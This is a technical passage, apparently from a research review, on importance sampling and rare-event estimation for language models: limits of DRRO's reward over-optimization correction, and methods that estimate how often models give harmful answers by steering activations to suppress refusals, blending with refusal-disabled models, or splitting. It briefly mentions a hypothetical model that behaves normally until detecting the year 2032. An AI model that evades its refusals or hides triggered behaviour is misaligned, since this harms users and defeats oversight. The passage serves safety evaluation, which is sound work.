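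More samples would fix this, but it would take a lot of them. A weight can't exceed 1, so a response's bonus can't exceed $\delta G \pi(y)$. For E, this ceiling is 0.04 in groups of four and 0.16 in groups of 16, and it reaches 0.60 only in groups of at least 61. The ceiling is lowest for rare responses, which DRRO's bonus is meant to protect.

### A guarantee that needs nearly equal weights

Wang and colleagues prove an error bound for the estimator. Let $U$ be the largest value $u$ can take, and $\nu$ its average under the proposal. The bound applies if

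$$K \ge 2\left(\frac{U}{\nu}\right)^2 \ln\frac{4}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the accepted chance of failure. The sample size has to grow with the square of the ratio between the largest weight and the average one. If the largest weight is ten times the average, the trainer needs a hundred times as many samples as with equal weights.

For 95% confidence, $\ln(4/0.05)$ is 4.38, so a group of 16 meets the condition only if

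$$\frac{U}{\nu} \le \sqrt{\frac{16}{2 \times 4.38}} \approx 1.35.$$

In the five-response example the ratio is 60, and the bound would require about 31,800 samples.

Even where the bound applies, it promises little. If the quantity being estimated lies between $-H$ and $H$, the guaranteed error is

$$4\,\frac{U}{\nu}\,H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\eta)}{2K}}.$$

At the smallest permitted $K$, this error bound equals $2H$, the largest possible difference between two numbers in $[-H, H]$. With 16 equal weights, it is $1.48H$. The trainer would need about 3,500 equally weighted samples to guarantee an error of at most $0.1H$.

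The bound gives a sufficient condition, so an estimate can be good without meeting it. Showing that a group of 16 is too small requires a result about how many samples are necessary.

### The number of samples grows exponentially with KL divergence

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that importance sampling needs roughly $e^L$ samples, where $L$ is the KL divergence from the target to the proposal. The method is accurate with far more samples than this, but fails for some quantities if there are far fewer.

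This is because a typical response from the target is about $e^L$ times as likely under the target as under the proposal. Such responses together therefore have a probability of only about $e^{-L}$ under the proposal, so it takes around $e^L$ draws from the proposal to get one.

A group of 16 can handle a target up to about $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$ nats from the policy. A target made up of only the highest-scoring sixteenth of the policy's responses is exactly $\ln 16$ nats away. Wang and colleagues' best GRPO policies are 39 nats from the starting policy, so estimating averages under them would take around $10^{17}$ samples from the starting policy.

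$e^L$ is only a rough guide when the logarithm of the weight varies a lot between responses. Write $\rho$ for the target's probability divided by the proposal's. With $n = e^{L+t}$ samples, Chatterjee and Diaconis bound the average error by

$$\|f\|\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P(\ln\rho > L + t/2)}\right),$$

where $\|f\|$ is the root mean square of the estimated quantity under the target, and the probability is also under the target. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that these theorems are more precise than the $e^L$ threshold for which the work is known. The first term falls slowly. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) calculates that it shrinks in proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, so bringing it down to 0.1 takes 10,000 times the threshold. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that their bounds may not be tight, so the real requirement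 can be much lower.

The second term matters in the five-response example. Here $L$ is 2.56 nats, which by itself suggests about 13 samples. But response E has a probability of 60% under the target and 1% under the policy, so 88% of groups of 13 don't contain it, and its estimated share in those groups is zero. The logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 2.2, almost as large as its mean. At $\tau = 0.2$, the target moves closer to the true maximum and $L$ rises to 4.6 nats, which suggests about 96 samples.

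Self-normalized estimates fail in a particularly misleading way when the sample is too small, because the weights sum to one no matter what the sample missed. Suppose the target is 12.8 nats from the policy and the group has 16 responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem then gives at least a 99.3% chance that every sampled response has a $\ln\rho$ of 7.8 or less. In that case, the estimate assigns all of the target's probability to responses with $\ln\rho \le 7.8$, even if the target gives them almost none.

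Other measures of distance lead to different rules. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derived necessary sample sizes from several measures and found that KL and chi-squared divergence give sharper conditions than total variation or Hellinger distance. The chi-squared rule concerns the variance of the estimate, which a few enormous weights can dominate. *Beyond exponential tilting* gives a case where the variance is infinite but the KL divergence is finite.

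In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, the proposal is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the same count for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which implies that about 3,700 samples are needed, whereas the variance rule implies 2.8 million.

### Effective sample size

A common summary of the weights is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative:

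$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_k u_k\right)^2}{\sum_k u_k^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

Four equal weights give an effective sample size of 4, while four weights dominated by one give a value close to 1. For a large sample of $K$ draws, the effective size is about $K/(1+\chi^2)$. In the five-response example, $1+\chi^2$ is 37.5, so 3,750 draws from the policy have an effective size of about 100.

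The effective sample size can be misleading in a small group. The group with A twice, B and C has an effective size of 3.0 out of 4, although it misses 82% of the target. Replacing C with E lowers the effective size to just over 1, even though E is the response that matters most. Discarding groups with a low effective sample size would therefore remove the ones that contain E.

Chatterjee and Diaconis found a similar problem with estimating the error from the variance of the weighted samples. In the coin example, that estimate was misleadingly small at sample sizes where the actual error was large, because nearly all the sampled weights were close to zero. They also proved that, for any chosen tolerance, a test based on this variance will probably be passed by a sample size that doesn't depend on the problem at all. (Their limit on that sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem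 shows a flaw in the reasoning and doesn't predict when the test will fail.)

They suggest using the largest weight's share of the total instead, averaged over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate once this average falls below, say, 0.01. A group of 16 can never pass that test, since the largest of 16 weights is at least one sixteenth of the total. The test can also be passed when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the proposal picks evenly from a million items, and the target puts half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss that one item, so its weights will all be equal and the largest will be only 0.001 of the total.

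### Responses the sampler cannot produce

Importance sampling also requires that the proposal can produce every response the target can produce. Wang and colleagues state this assumption, but their sampler's top-p cutoff drops the least likely tokens at each step. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) writes out the resulting policy, which gives the dropped tokens a probability of zero and rescales the probabilities of the others to sum to one.

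The exact target puts nearly all its weight on gibberish, so most of that weight is on strings the sampler can't write. The KL divergence from the target to the sampler is therefore infinite, and no number of samples would be enough to estimate the target. As the group grows, the estimate approaches a different target, restricted to strings the sampler can write. That target is probably better to train on, but it isn't the objective in the theorems.

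Without the top-p cutoff, the divergence would be finite but still far too large. If the policy gave a randomly chosen token a typical probability of $e^{-17}$, which is only a guess, the divergence for 128 tokens would be about 650 nats.

The cutoff could also distort the weights of responses that do appear. The kept tokens have at least 95% of the probability at each step, so the sampler's probability for a token is up to 1/0.95 times the model's. Over 128 tokens, these ratios can multiply to a factor of about 710. Wang and colleagues' software recalculates the probabilities after sampling. If it uses the model's full distribution, each weight is off by a factor between 1 and about 710, which varies by response.

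The policy-weighted log-sum-exp avoids most of these problems. Its target is proportional to $\pi e^{a/\tau}$, so dividing by $\pi$ in step 2 leaves weights of $e^{a/\tau}$, and a string the policy never writes has zero probability under the target. In the five-response example, this target is 0.19 nats from the policy, compared with 2.56 for the unweighted one. Being closer to the policy makes the policy-weighted log-sum-exp much easier to estimate, but also leaves it much further below the true maximum.

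### The formula used in training

With the scaled budget $\tilde\delta$ and each response's share $\tilde\pi_k$ of the group's total probability, the training algorithm calculates

$$\tilde u_k = \frac{1}{\tilde\pi_k}\exp\left(\frac{r_k - \tilde\delta\tilde\pi_k}{\tau}\right), \qquad \tilde w_k = \frac{\tilde u_k}{\sum_l \tilde u_l}, \qquad \text{bonus}_k = \tilde\delta\, G\, \tilde w_k\, \tilde\pi_k.$$

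The algorithm adds the bonus to the proxy reward before GRPO's usual normalization.

Normalizing within the group divides all the probabilities by the same number, so it doesn't make them any more equal. As an example, suppose $\tau = 2$, $\tilde\delta = 10$, and a group of four responses has equal proxy rewards and log-probabilities of 0, −5, −10 and −20 relative to the most likely one.

| Relative log-probability | Group-normalized probability | Weight | Bonus |
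|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| −5 | 0.0067 | $3.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| −10 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| −20 | $2.0 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.99995 | $8.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The least likely response has nearly all the weight, but every bonus is below $10^{-6}$. The formula multiplies each weight by a probability, and that response's probability is close to zero. If all four responses were equally likely, each would have a weight of 0.25 and a bonus of 2.5.

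Differences in proxy reward would rarely change this. At $\tau = 2$, one nat of log-probability affects a weight as much as two units of reward, so the last response's reward would have to be about 40 units lower to cancel the 20-nat advantage from its rarity.

Gaps of this size are probably common between real responses. If the log-probability of each token varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the totals for 128-token responses would have a standard deviation of about 11 nats. The most and least likely of 16 responses would then differ by 40 nats on average. With equal rewards, groups of 16 and a budget of 40, every bonus is below 0.01 when this difference exceeds about 11 nats.

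These figures are calculated from the published formula, not measured in training. The formula uses the probability of a whole response, with no adjustment for length. An implementation that averaged log-probabilities over the tokens would give very different bonuses. For four 128-token responses, the gaps of 5, 10 and 20 nats would shrink to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16, and the bonuses would be 2.27, 2.39, 2.51 and 2.75. These bonuses are large enough to matter, and they slightly favour the less likely responses, as DRRO is designed to do.

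The effect of soft DRRO depends heavily on which probabilities it uses. With whole-response probabilities, it would often be almost identical to plain GRPO, whereas hard DRRO always gives one response the full budget.

### A budget that grows during training

Wang and colleagues' dynamic budget grows as the policy moves away from its starting point $\pi_0$:

$$\tilde\delta = \tilde\delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

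In the reported runs, they set $\alpha$ to 10, smooth the KL estimate over 20 updates, and put no upper or lower limit on the budget. They don't give the initial budget $\tilde\delta_0$ for these runs, and without one the bonus would start at zero.

The best dynamic runs peaked 32 nats from the starting policy. If the budget is computed from the KL divergence of whole responses, as the formula indicates, it would have been about 320 by then, eight times the fixed budget of 40. The bonuses in the table above would still be negligible at that budget, with the largest only about $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$.

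### How well DRRO performed

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 300 updates on opening messages from a public set of conversations, using groups of 16. They ran each method with five random seeds. Every five updates, they used both reward models to score new responses to 512 held-out prompts.

| Method | Peak gain in gold reward | Gain in proxy reward at that point | KL from the start (nats) |
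|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft bonus and dynamic budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| DRRO, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

The ensembles combine five small reward models. BSPO discourages responses unlike those in the preference data, and InfoRM subtracts a penalty computed from a compressed representation of the response.

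Soft DRRO with a dynamic budget had the highest peak, 13% above GRPO's. Hard DRRO, which uses the sampled maximum directly, did slightly worse than uncorrected GRPO. That fits the earlier calculation, in which the bonus usually went to the wrong response in the group, but a difference of 0.10 between averages of five runs could also be chance.

The soft bonus and the dynamic budget change together in the table, so it can't show which was responsible for the improvement. Wang and colleagues also tested all four combinations of hard or soft bonus and fixed or dynamic budget. They present the results as curves and report that both changes helped and that combining them worked best.

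It is also unclear how the soft bonus helped. If the bonuses were as small as the published formula suggests, soft DRRO should have performed about as well as GRPO. The 0.16 gap could mean that the code treats probabilities differently, that log-probabilities within a group are closer than assumed here, or that the runs differed by chance. Recording the average bonus size during training would help settle this.

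Tuning may account for part of the lead. Wang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings for the soft dynamic version (five values of $\alpha$ and four temperatures) and three budgets for the fixed hard version. They don't describe a similar search for the other methods. The best of 20 noisy results is likely to be partly luck, though they appear to have rerun the chosen setting for the main comparison, which would remove much of that luck. The chosen $\alpha$ of 10 was also the largest they tried, so a higher value might do better.

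All the peaks are somewhat optimistic, because each is the best of 61 checkpoints as scored by the gold model. A developer without a gold model wouldn't know when to stop. The gold model also labelled the 20,000 response pairs used to fine-tune the proxy, so the experiment tests the errors a smaller model makes when imitating a larger one, and human preferences could differ from both.

DRO's low score is consistent with Wang and colleagues' argument that protecting the reward itself is too cautious. But part of the low score could come from a bad estimate of the probability of the most likely response, which is the hidden maximum in DRO.

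None of the reported comparisons varies the group size. Wang and colleagues ran some exploratory tests with groups of eight, but these also differed in other settings and were left out of the main results. Testing groups of 8, 16, 64 and 256 would show whether a better estimate of the soft adversarial distribution improves the gold reward. DRRO may work well despite a poor estimate, or a better one may improve it further.

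Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other proxies. With the small reward model before fine-tuning, which agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of response pairs, over-optimization was stronger and the methods' gold rewards differed more. With a larger reward model, which agreed on 95.2% of pairs, all the methods performed similarly. DRRO's advantage was clearest with the main proxy, which had 85.7% agreement. The researchers suggest that a very weak proxy gives every method too little to learn from, while a nearly perfect one leaves little to correct.

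## Sampling from a distribution in which bad responses are common

In the five-response example, DRRO's estimates go wrong mainly because the policy gives response E only 1% of the time. A trainer can instead sample from an altered model that gives bad responses often, then use importance weights to estimate how often the policy itself would give them. Engineers and financial analysts have long used this method, called importance sampling, to estimate the probability of rare events. However, it estimates a probability, not the maximum in DRRO's objective.

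### From a maximum to a probability

In the carpet example, the trainer might call an answer dangerous if its harm score is above 30, and ask how likely the policy is to give such an answer. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is dangerous and 0 if it isn't. The probability is then

$$\mu = \sum_y \pi(y)\,h(y) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[h].$$

This is an ordinary average, so one extremely rare string can hardly change it, and the proof that no rule can recover the maximum from a sample doesn't apply to it.

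For many purposes, $\mu$ is also the more useful number. If $\mu$ is one in a million and the model answers ten million such questions, its developer should expect about ten dangerous answers. The developer can also repeat the estimate for several thresholds to find the score that a response has only a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding. But this doesn't reveal the maximum, because the probability of exceeding a high threshold can be too small to distinguish from zero.

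The main obstacle is the number of responses needed. With $N$ samples from the policy, the estimate of a small $\mu$ has a relative standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N\mu}$. Reducing this to 10% takes 100 million responses for a one-in-a-million event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about $10^{11}$ for a one-in-a-billion event.

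### The ideal proposal

Importance sampling draws $N$ responses from a proposal $q$ and calculates

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(y_k)}{q(y_k)}\,h(y_k).$$

We can compute a response's exact probability under both models, so the weights need no normalizing. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ can produce every dangerous response that $\pi$ can. How much it varies depends on $q$.

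Suppose D and E are the bad responses in the five-response example, so $\mu = 0.05$.

| Proposal | Probability of D | Probability of E | Weight of D | Weight of E | Relative standard deviation, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 4% | 1% | 1 | 1 | 44% |
| Balanced | 40% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Lopsided | 0.1% | 49.9% | 40 | 0.02 | 253% |
| Ideal | 80% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0% |

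The balanced proposal needs 19 times fewer samples than the policy for the same accuracy. The lopsided one produces bad responses just as often but is much worse than sampling from the policy. Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two effects:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the probability that the proposal gives a bad response. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much the mix of bad responses under the policy differs from the mix under the proposal. Both the balanced and the lopsided proposal have $r = 0.5$, but $\chi^2$ is 0 for the balanced one and 319 for the lopsided one. A good proposal therefore makes bad responses common while keeping their proportions the same as under the policy.

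The ideal proposal, $\pi(y)h(y)/\mu$, gives only bad responses and keeps their proportions exactly. A single sample from it would reveal $\mu$ with no error. Unfortunately, its formula contains $\mu$, which is the unknown. To write a response from it one token at a time, the trainer would have to multiply the policy's probability for each possible next token by

$$\frac{g(\text{text so far plus that token})}{g(\text{text so far})},$$

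where $g$ is the chance that the policy will end up with a bad response if it continues from that text. Before the first token, $g$ is $\mu$ itself. Calculating $g$ exactly means adding up all possible continuations, and Yang and colleagues point out that even GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token texts. The trainer could also sample from the policy and keep only the bad responses, but each one would take $1/\mu$ draws on average, which is the cost they wanted to avoid.

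### The same request 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often plain sampling misses harmful answers. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each request, they took one greedy answer, which uses the most likely token at each step, and 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring at least 0.75 as harmful.

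| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but with over 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more.

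Judge errors could explain part of the rise. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 as harmful would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model always refused. This judge seems more accurate than that, because even if every harmful answer it found from Olmo were a mistake, its error rate on Olmo's refusals would be about 2 in 100,000. Its error rate could be higher on the other models' refusals.

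### Keeping the weights under control

To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use an altered copy of each model as the proposal. They adjust the copy's internal activity while it writes, which makes it refuse less often. A stronger adjustment produces harmful answers more often, but those answers differ more from the original model's, so the weights vary more. Two further steps limit this variation.

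The first is to mix the two models at every token. If the original model's probabilities get a share $\lambda$ of the mixture, the weight of one token can't exceed $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ that limit is 2, but over 128 tokens the limits multiply to $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. So the weights are finite but can still be very large.

They also switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. The remaining tokens then have the same probabilities under both models, so they don't affect the weight. If the switch comes after 10 tokens and $\lambda$ is 0.5, no response can have a weight above 1,024. This works well if the opening words largely determine whether the model refuses.

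Angell and colleagues choose the strength of the adjustment, the mixing share and the switching point together. They generate answers with many random settings, then pick the setting under which the harmful answers, weighted by their importance, are most likely. This approximately minimizes the KL divergence from the ideal proposal. They choose the setting using 10% of the requests and use it for the rest.

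The reweighted estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. The comparison is weak evidence of accuracy below that level, because even an event with probability $10^{-4}$ occurs only once on average in 10,000 plain samples, and 37% of the time it doesn't occur at all. The paper also reports much smaller estimates, down to $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request, which are too small to check by plain sampling.

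Rewording a request often changed the estimate far more than estimation error did. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without asking it to get around safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about $10^{-7}$ with the original wording and 0.28 with the most harmful paraphrase. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be an overestimate, but plain sampling showed the same pattern. When Llama-3.1-8B was sampled 100 times per prompt on a subset of 100 requests, it gave at least one harmful answer for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the most harmful paraphrases. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the risk across prompts.

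Yang and colleagues instead alter the model's weights, training a copy to make the rare event more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. They strengthen the penalty when the effective sample size gets too low. Their training signal doesn't have to define the event exactly. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs doesn't need harmful examples, which are hard to get for very rare failures.

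They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. In most tests, the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in the output. They could measure the probability of such events accurately because a model gives every token a probability at each step, whether or not it picks that token. Adding up the chosen token's probabilities in each ordinary sample until it appears, then averaging over the samples, gives an accurate estimate even if the token never appears in any of them.

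For events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training the proposal was counted. The individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each on GPT-2, about 19 in 20 were within a factor of 16 of the true value. The events were also easier than most real failures, since the researchers knew exactly which token to favour in training.

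### Rare outputs from random inputs

A failure can also be rare because few inputs trigger it. Wu and Hilton (2025) studied this case with transformers of one to four layers in *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*. They drew inputs at random from a known distribution and estimated how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare token. For reference, they ran about four billion random inputs from each distribution.

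The paper compares two methods. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the model output the token, then reweights them. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model and uses it to calculate how often the model would output the token, without having to find an input that produces it. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

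Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in that result. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no triggering input. Every term in the importance-sampling sum is then zero, so the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton used measures of error that are undefined at zero, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This adjustment can't be made in practice, because the true probabilities are unknown, and it may have helped importance sampling by replacing its zeros with small positive numbers.

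Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that handles zeros directly. For a true probability $\mu$ and an estimate $\hat\mu$, it is

$$\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu} (t-\mu)(t+\varepsilon)^{-a}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $a$ sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible and $a = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. With $a = 2$, the low estimate gets 4.8 times the penalty of the high one. For any $a$, reporting an honest estimate gives the best expected score.

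### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Parulekar and Liu's own estimator uses multilevel splitting, a method that approaches the rare event in stages. Suppose a response counts as a failure if it scores at least 60. A tenth of all responses score at least 10, a tenth of those score at least 20, and so on up to 60. The probability of a failure is then

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-6}.$$

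Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample:

1. Draw 1,000 responses and record the share that score at least 10. This will be about 100 of them.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Change each copy at random, but reject any change that lowers its score below 10. The copies gradually become different responses.
4. Record the share that now score at least 20, and repeat from step 2 with the higher level.
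5. After the sixth level, multiply the six shares together.

If the random changes made the copies fully independent, the estimate would have a relative standard deviation of about 23%. This would take six sets of 1,000 responses, plus the computation needed to make the changes, whereas plain sampling would need about 18 million responses for the same accuracy.

The method needs a score that rises gradually as responses get closer to the failure. In the carpet example, almost every answer scores 3 or less and the dangerous one scores 40. If no answers score in between, the responses the trainer keeps at each level are no closer to the dangerous answer than the ones discarded, and splitting offers no advantage.

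Text is also hard to change by small random amounts, so Parulekar and Liu change the model's internal activations, which are continuous. They rate the activations by how far the target token's score is above or below the highest score among the other tokens. They draw the activations from a distribution fitted to those that real inputs produce. If that distribution is wrong in the tail, the estimate will be wrong too. Some of the extreme activations may also not correspond to any possible text.

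On Wu and Hilton's tests, the best method depended on the penalty. With $a = 1.5$, splitting had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. With $a = 2$, activation extrapolation did better, because it tends to overestimate and this setting penalizes underestimates. The reference values for the true probabilities were also uncertain. An event with probability $10^{-9}$ occurs only about four times in four billion inputs, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%.

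Splitting also works on partly written responses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause generation at regular intervals, copy promising texts and drop some of the others. The original model writes all the text. Suppose 16 partial answers each have a weight of 1/16, and one looks promising. The method might continue with eight copies of that one and eight of the other 15. The eight copies share the promising answer's weight, so each has 1/128, and the eight other answers share the weight of all 15, so each has 15/128. If two of the promising copies end up harmful and nothing else does, the estimate is 2/128, or 1.6%.

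The estimate is correct on average no matter how the trainer decides which texts are promising, but a poor choice makes it noisier. In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text with a probability of about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The best versions that used the model's internal state to choose which texts to copy were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while using a toxicity score of the unfinished text made the method less than half as efficient as plain sampling.

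Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this test. Its estimates had a standard deviation of $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ across 40 runs. Plain sampling with the same budget would be expected to give about $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$, so the altered proposal did not help here. The 10- to 20-fold savings evidently depend on how well the proposal suits the task.

### Predicting from a less safe model

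Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, use extrapolation instead of importance weights. They blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose refusals have been largely disabled, and vary the share $s$ that comes from the original model. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of $s$ where compliance is common. The logarithm of that rate falls roughly linearly as $s$ rises, so they extend the line to $s = 1$ to estimate the original model's rate.

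Suppose the blend complies 10% of the time at $s = 0.6$, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8. The line then predicts a rate of $10^{-5}$ at $s = 1$. If the true curve fell half as steeply after 0.8, the rate at $s = 1$ would be $10^{-4}$, but the measurements up to 0.8 would be the same.

The claim of 30 times fewer rollouts (sampled responses) is about sorting requests. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the original model refused 100 times in a row, and tested how well each method could separate those the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. Their measure depends only on the order of the predictions, so multiplying every estimate by 100 would not change the result. The reduction in rollouts therefore doesn't show how accurate the predicted rates are.

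The method beat importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri's version of importance sampling drew whole responses from the less safe model, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues used to stabilize the weights. They tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and they warn that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

### Training against an estimated probability

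A developer who can estimate the probability of a failure could also train the model to reduce it. Wu and Hilton argue that this would generalize adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model to handle them correctly. For failures among a policy's responses, the link is visible in the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln\mu = \frac{\mathbb{E}_q\big[w\,h\,\nabla_\theta \ln\pi\big]}{\mathbb{E}_q\big[w\,h\big]}, \qquad w = \frac{\pi}{q}.$$

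To reduce $\mu$, the trainer lowers the probability of each failure sampled from the proposal, in proportion to its importance weight. Adversarial training is similar but usually doesn't account for how likely each failure is. A method that needs no examples, such as activation extrapolation, could in principle also reduce failures that nobody has found. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search might never produce an input that triggers the change.

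Training on importance-sampling estimates is risky because a proposal can miss a whole kind of failure. With 100 samples, the lopsided proposal from the five-response example has a 90% chance of never producing D. In that case, the estimate is about 0.010, with an apparent standard error of 0.001, although the true value is 0.050. All the bad responses in the sample have the same weight, so the problem can't be detected from the weights. If the trainer stopped the policy from ever giving E, the estimate would usually fall to zero, even though 80% of the original risk came from D.

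The effective sample size, which Yang and colleagues monitor during training, can't rule out this problem either, as they point out themselves.

Liu and colleagues produced this error on purpose. They tuned a proposal to find stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused its samples to estimate how often the score reached lower thresholds. The table gives the estimates per million stories.

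| Threshold | About a million plain samples | Proposal tuned for 5 | Splitting, guided by the model's internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 45 | 42 |
| 4.5 | 66 | 53 | 68 |
| 4 | 122 | 78 | 121 |
| 3 | 289 | 121 | 285 |

The proposal was accurate for the event it was built for, but at the lowest threshold its estimate was 58% too low. Tuning a new proposal would help, provided the trainer realized the first definition was too narrow. Splitting did better because all its responses come from the original model, including those that the first definition didn't count.

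### Search finds worse cases but not their frequency

On Roy and colleagues' simulated optical devices, optimized search always found a larger error than random testing did. In language models, red-teaming tools search for prompts that produce harmful answers. One success proves that a failure is possible, but as both Yang and colleagues and Parulekar and Liu stress, it doesn't show how often the failure happens. The probability of the response found is a lower bound on $\mu$, but for a typical 128-token text this bound might be only $e^{-64}$.

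*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimating how often rare responses occur from exploring what they are like, and uses a Markov chain for both. The chain repeatedly changes a text and tends to keep changes that raise the text's score. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with known probabilities, it found none with a probability below about $10^{-5}$. They suggest that small changes rarely lead from one kind of failing text to another.

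In DRRO, a search could find a response with a higher uncovered reward than any in the group, which would improve the estimate of the worst-case regret. But that response would hardly affect training if the trainer followed the exact gradient, which multiplies the bonus by the response's probability. For a response with probability $e^{-64}$, a bonus of 40 would contribute only about $6 \times 10^{-27}$. The trainer could leave out the probability, but it would then be optimizing a different objective.

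## Larger groups and the best or worst of k responses

A trainer who doesn't want to build an altered model can draw more responses from the policy instead. The compute needed to generate and score them is proportional to the group size $G$, so 256 responses take 16 times as much compute as 16. As $G$ grows, the best and worst scores in the group become more extreme, but far more slowly than the compute increases.

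### How far a larger group reaches

If the trainer draws $G$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, which can be a reward or a harm score, the kept response follows a distribution called best-of-$G$. The KL divergence of this distribution from the policy measures how far selecting from $G$ responses can shift the output from typical behaviour.

To find the divergence, give each response a rank $u$, the share of the policy's responses that score lower. If no two responses tie, the rank of an ordinary draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $G$ has a rank below $u$ only if all $G$ draws do, which has probability $u^G$. Best-of-$G$ therefore produces a response of rank $u$ at $G u^{G-1}$ times the policy's rate. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio under best-of-$G$, where $\ln u$ averages $-1/G$:

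$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln G + (G-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln G - \frac{G-1}{G}.$$

Stiennon and colleagues gave this formula in 2020 in their work on training models to summarize, and Gao and colleagues used it to compare best-of-$n$ sampling with reinforcement learning.

| Group size | Cost relative to 16 | KL divergence of best-of-$G$ from the policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 256 | 16 | 4.5 |
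| 4,096 | 256 | 7.3 |

Each doubling of the group moves best-of-$G$ about 0.7 nats further from the starting policy. Wang and colleagues' GRPO runs peaked at about 39 nats, and best-of-$G$ would need a group of about $2 \times 10^{17}$ to get that far. Training gets that far because it updates the policy in many small steps and samples from the updated policy after each one.

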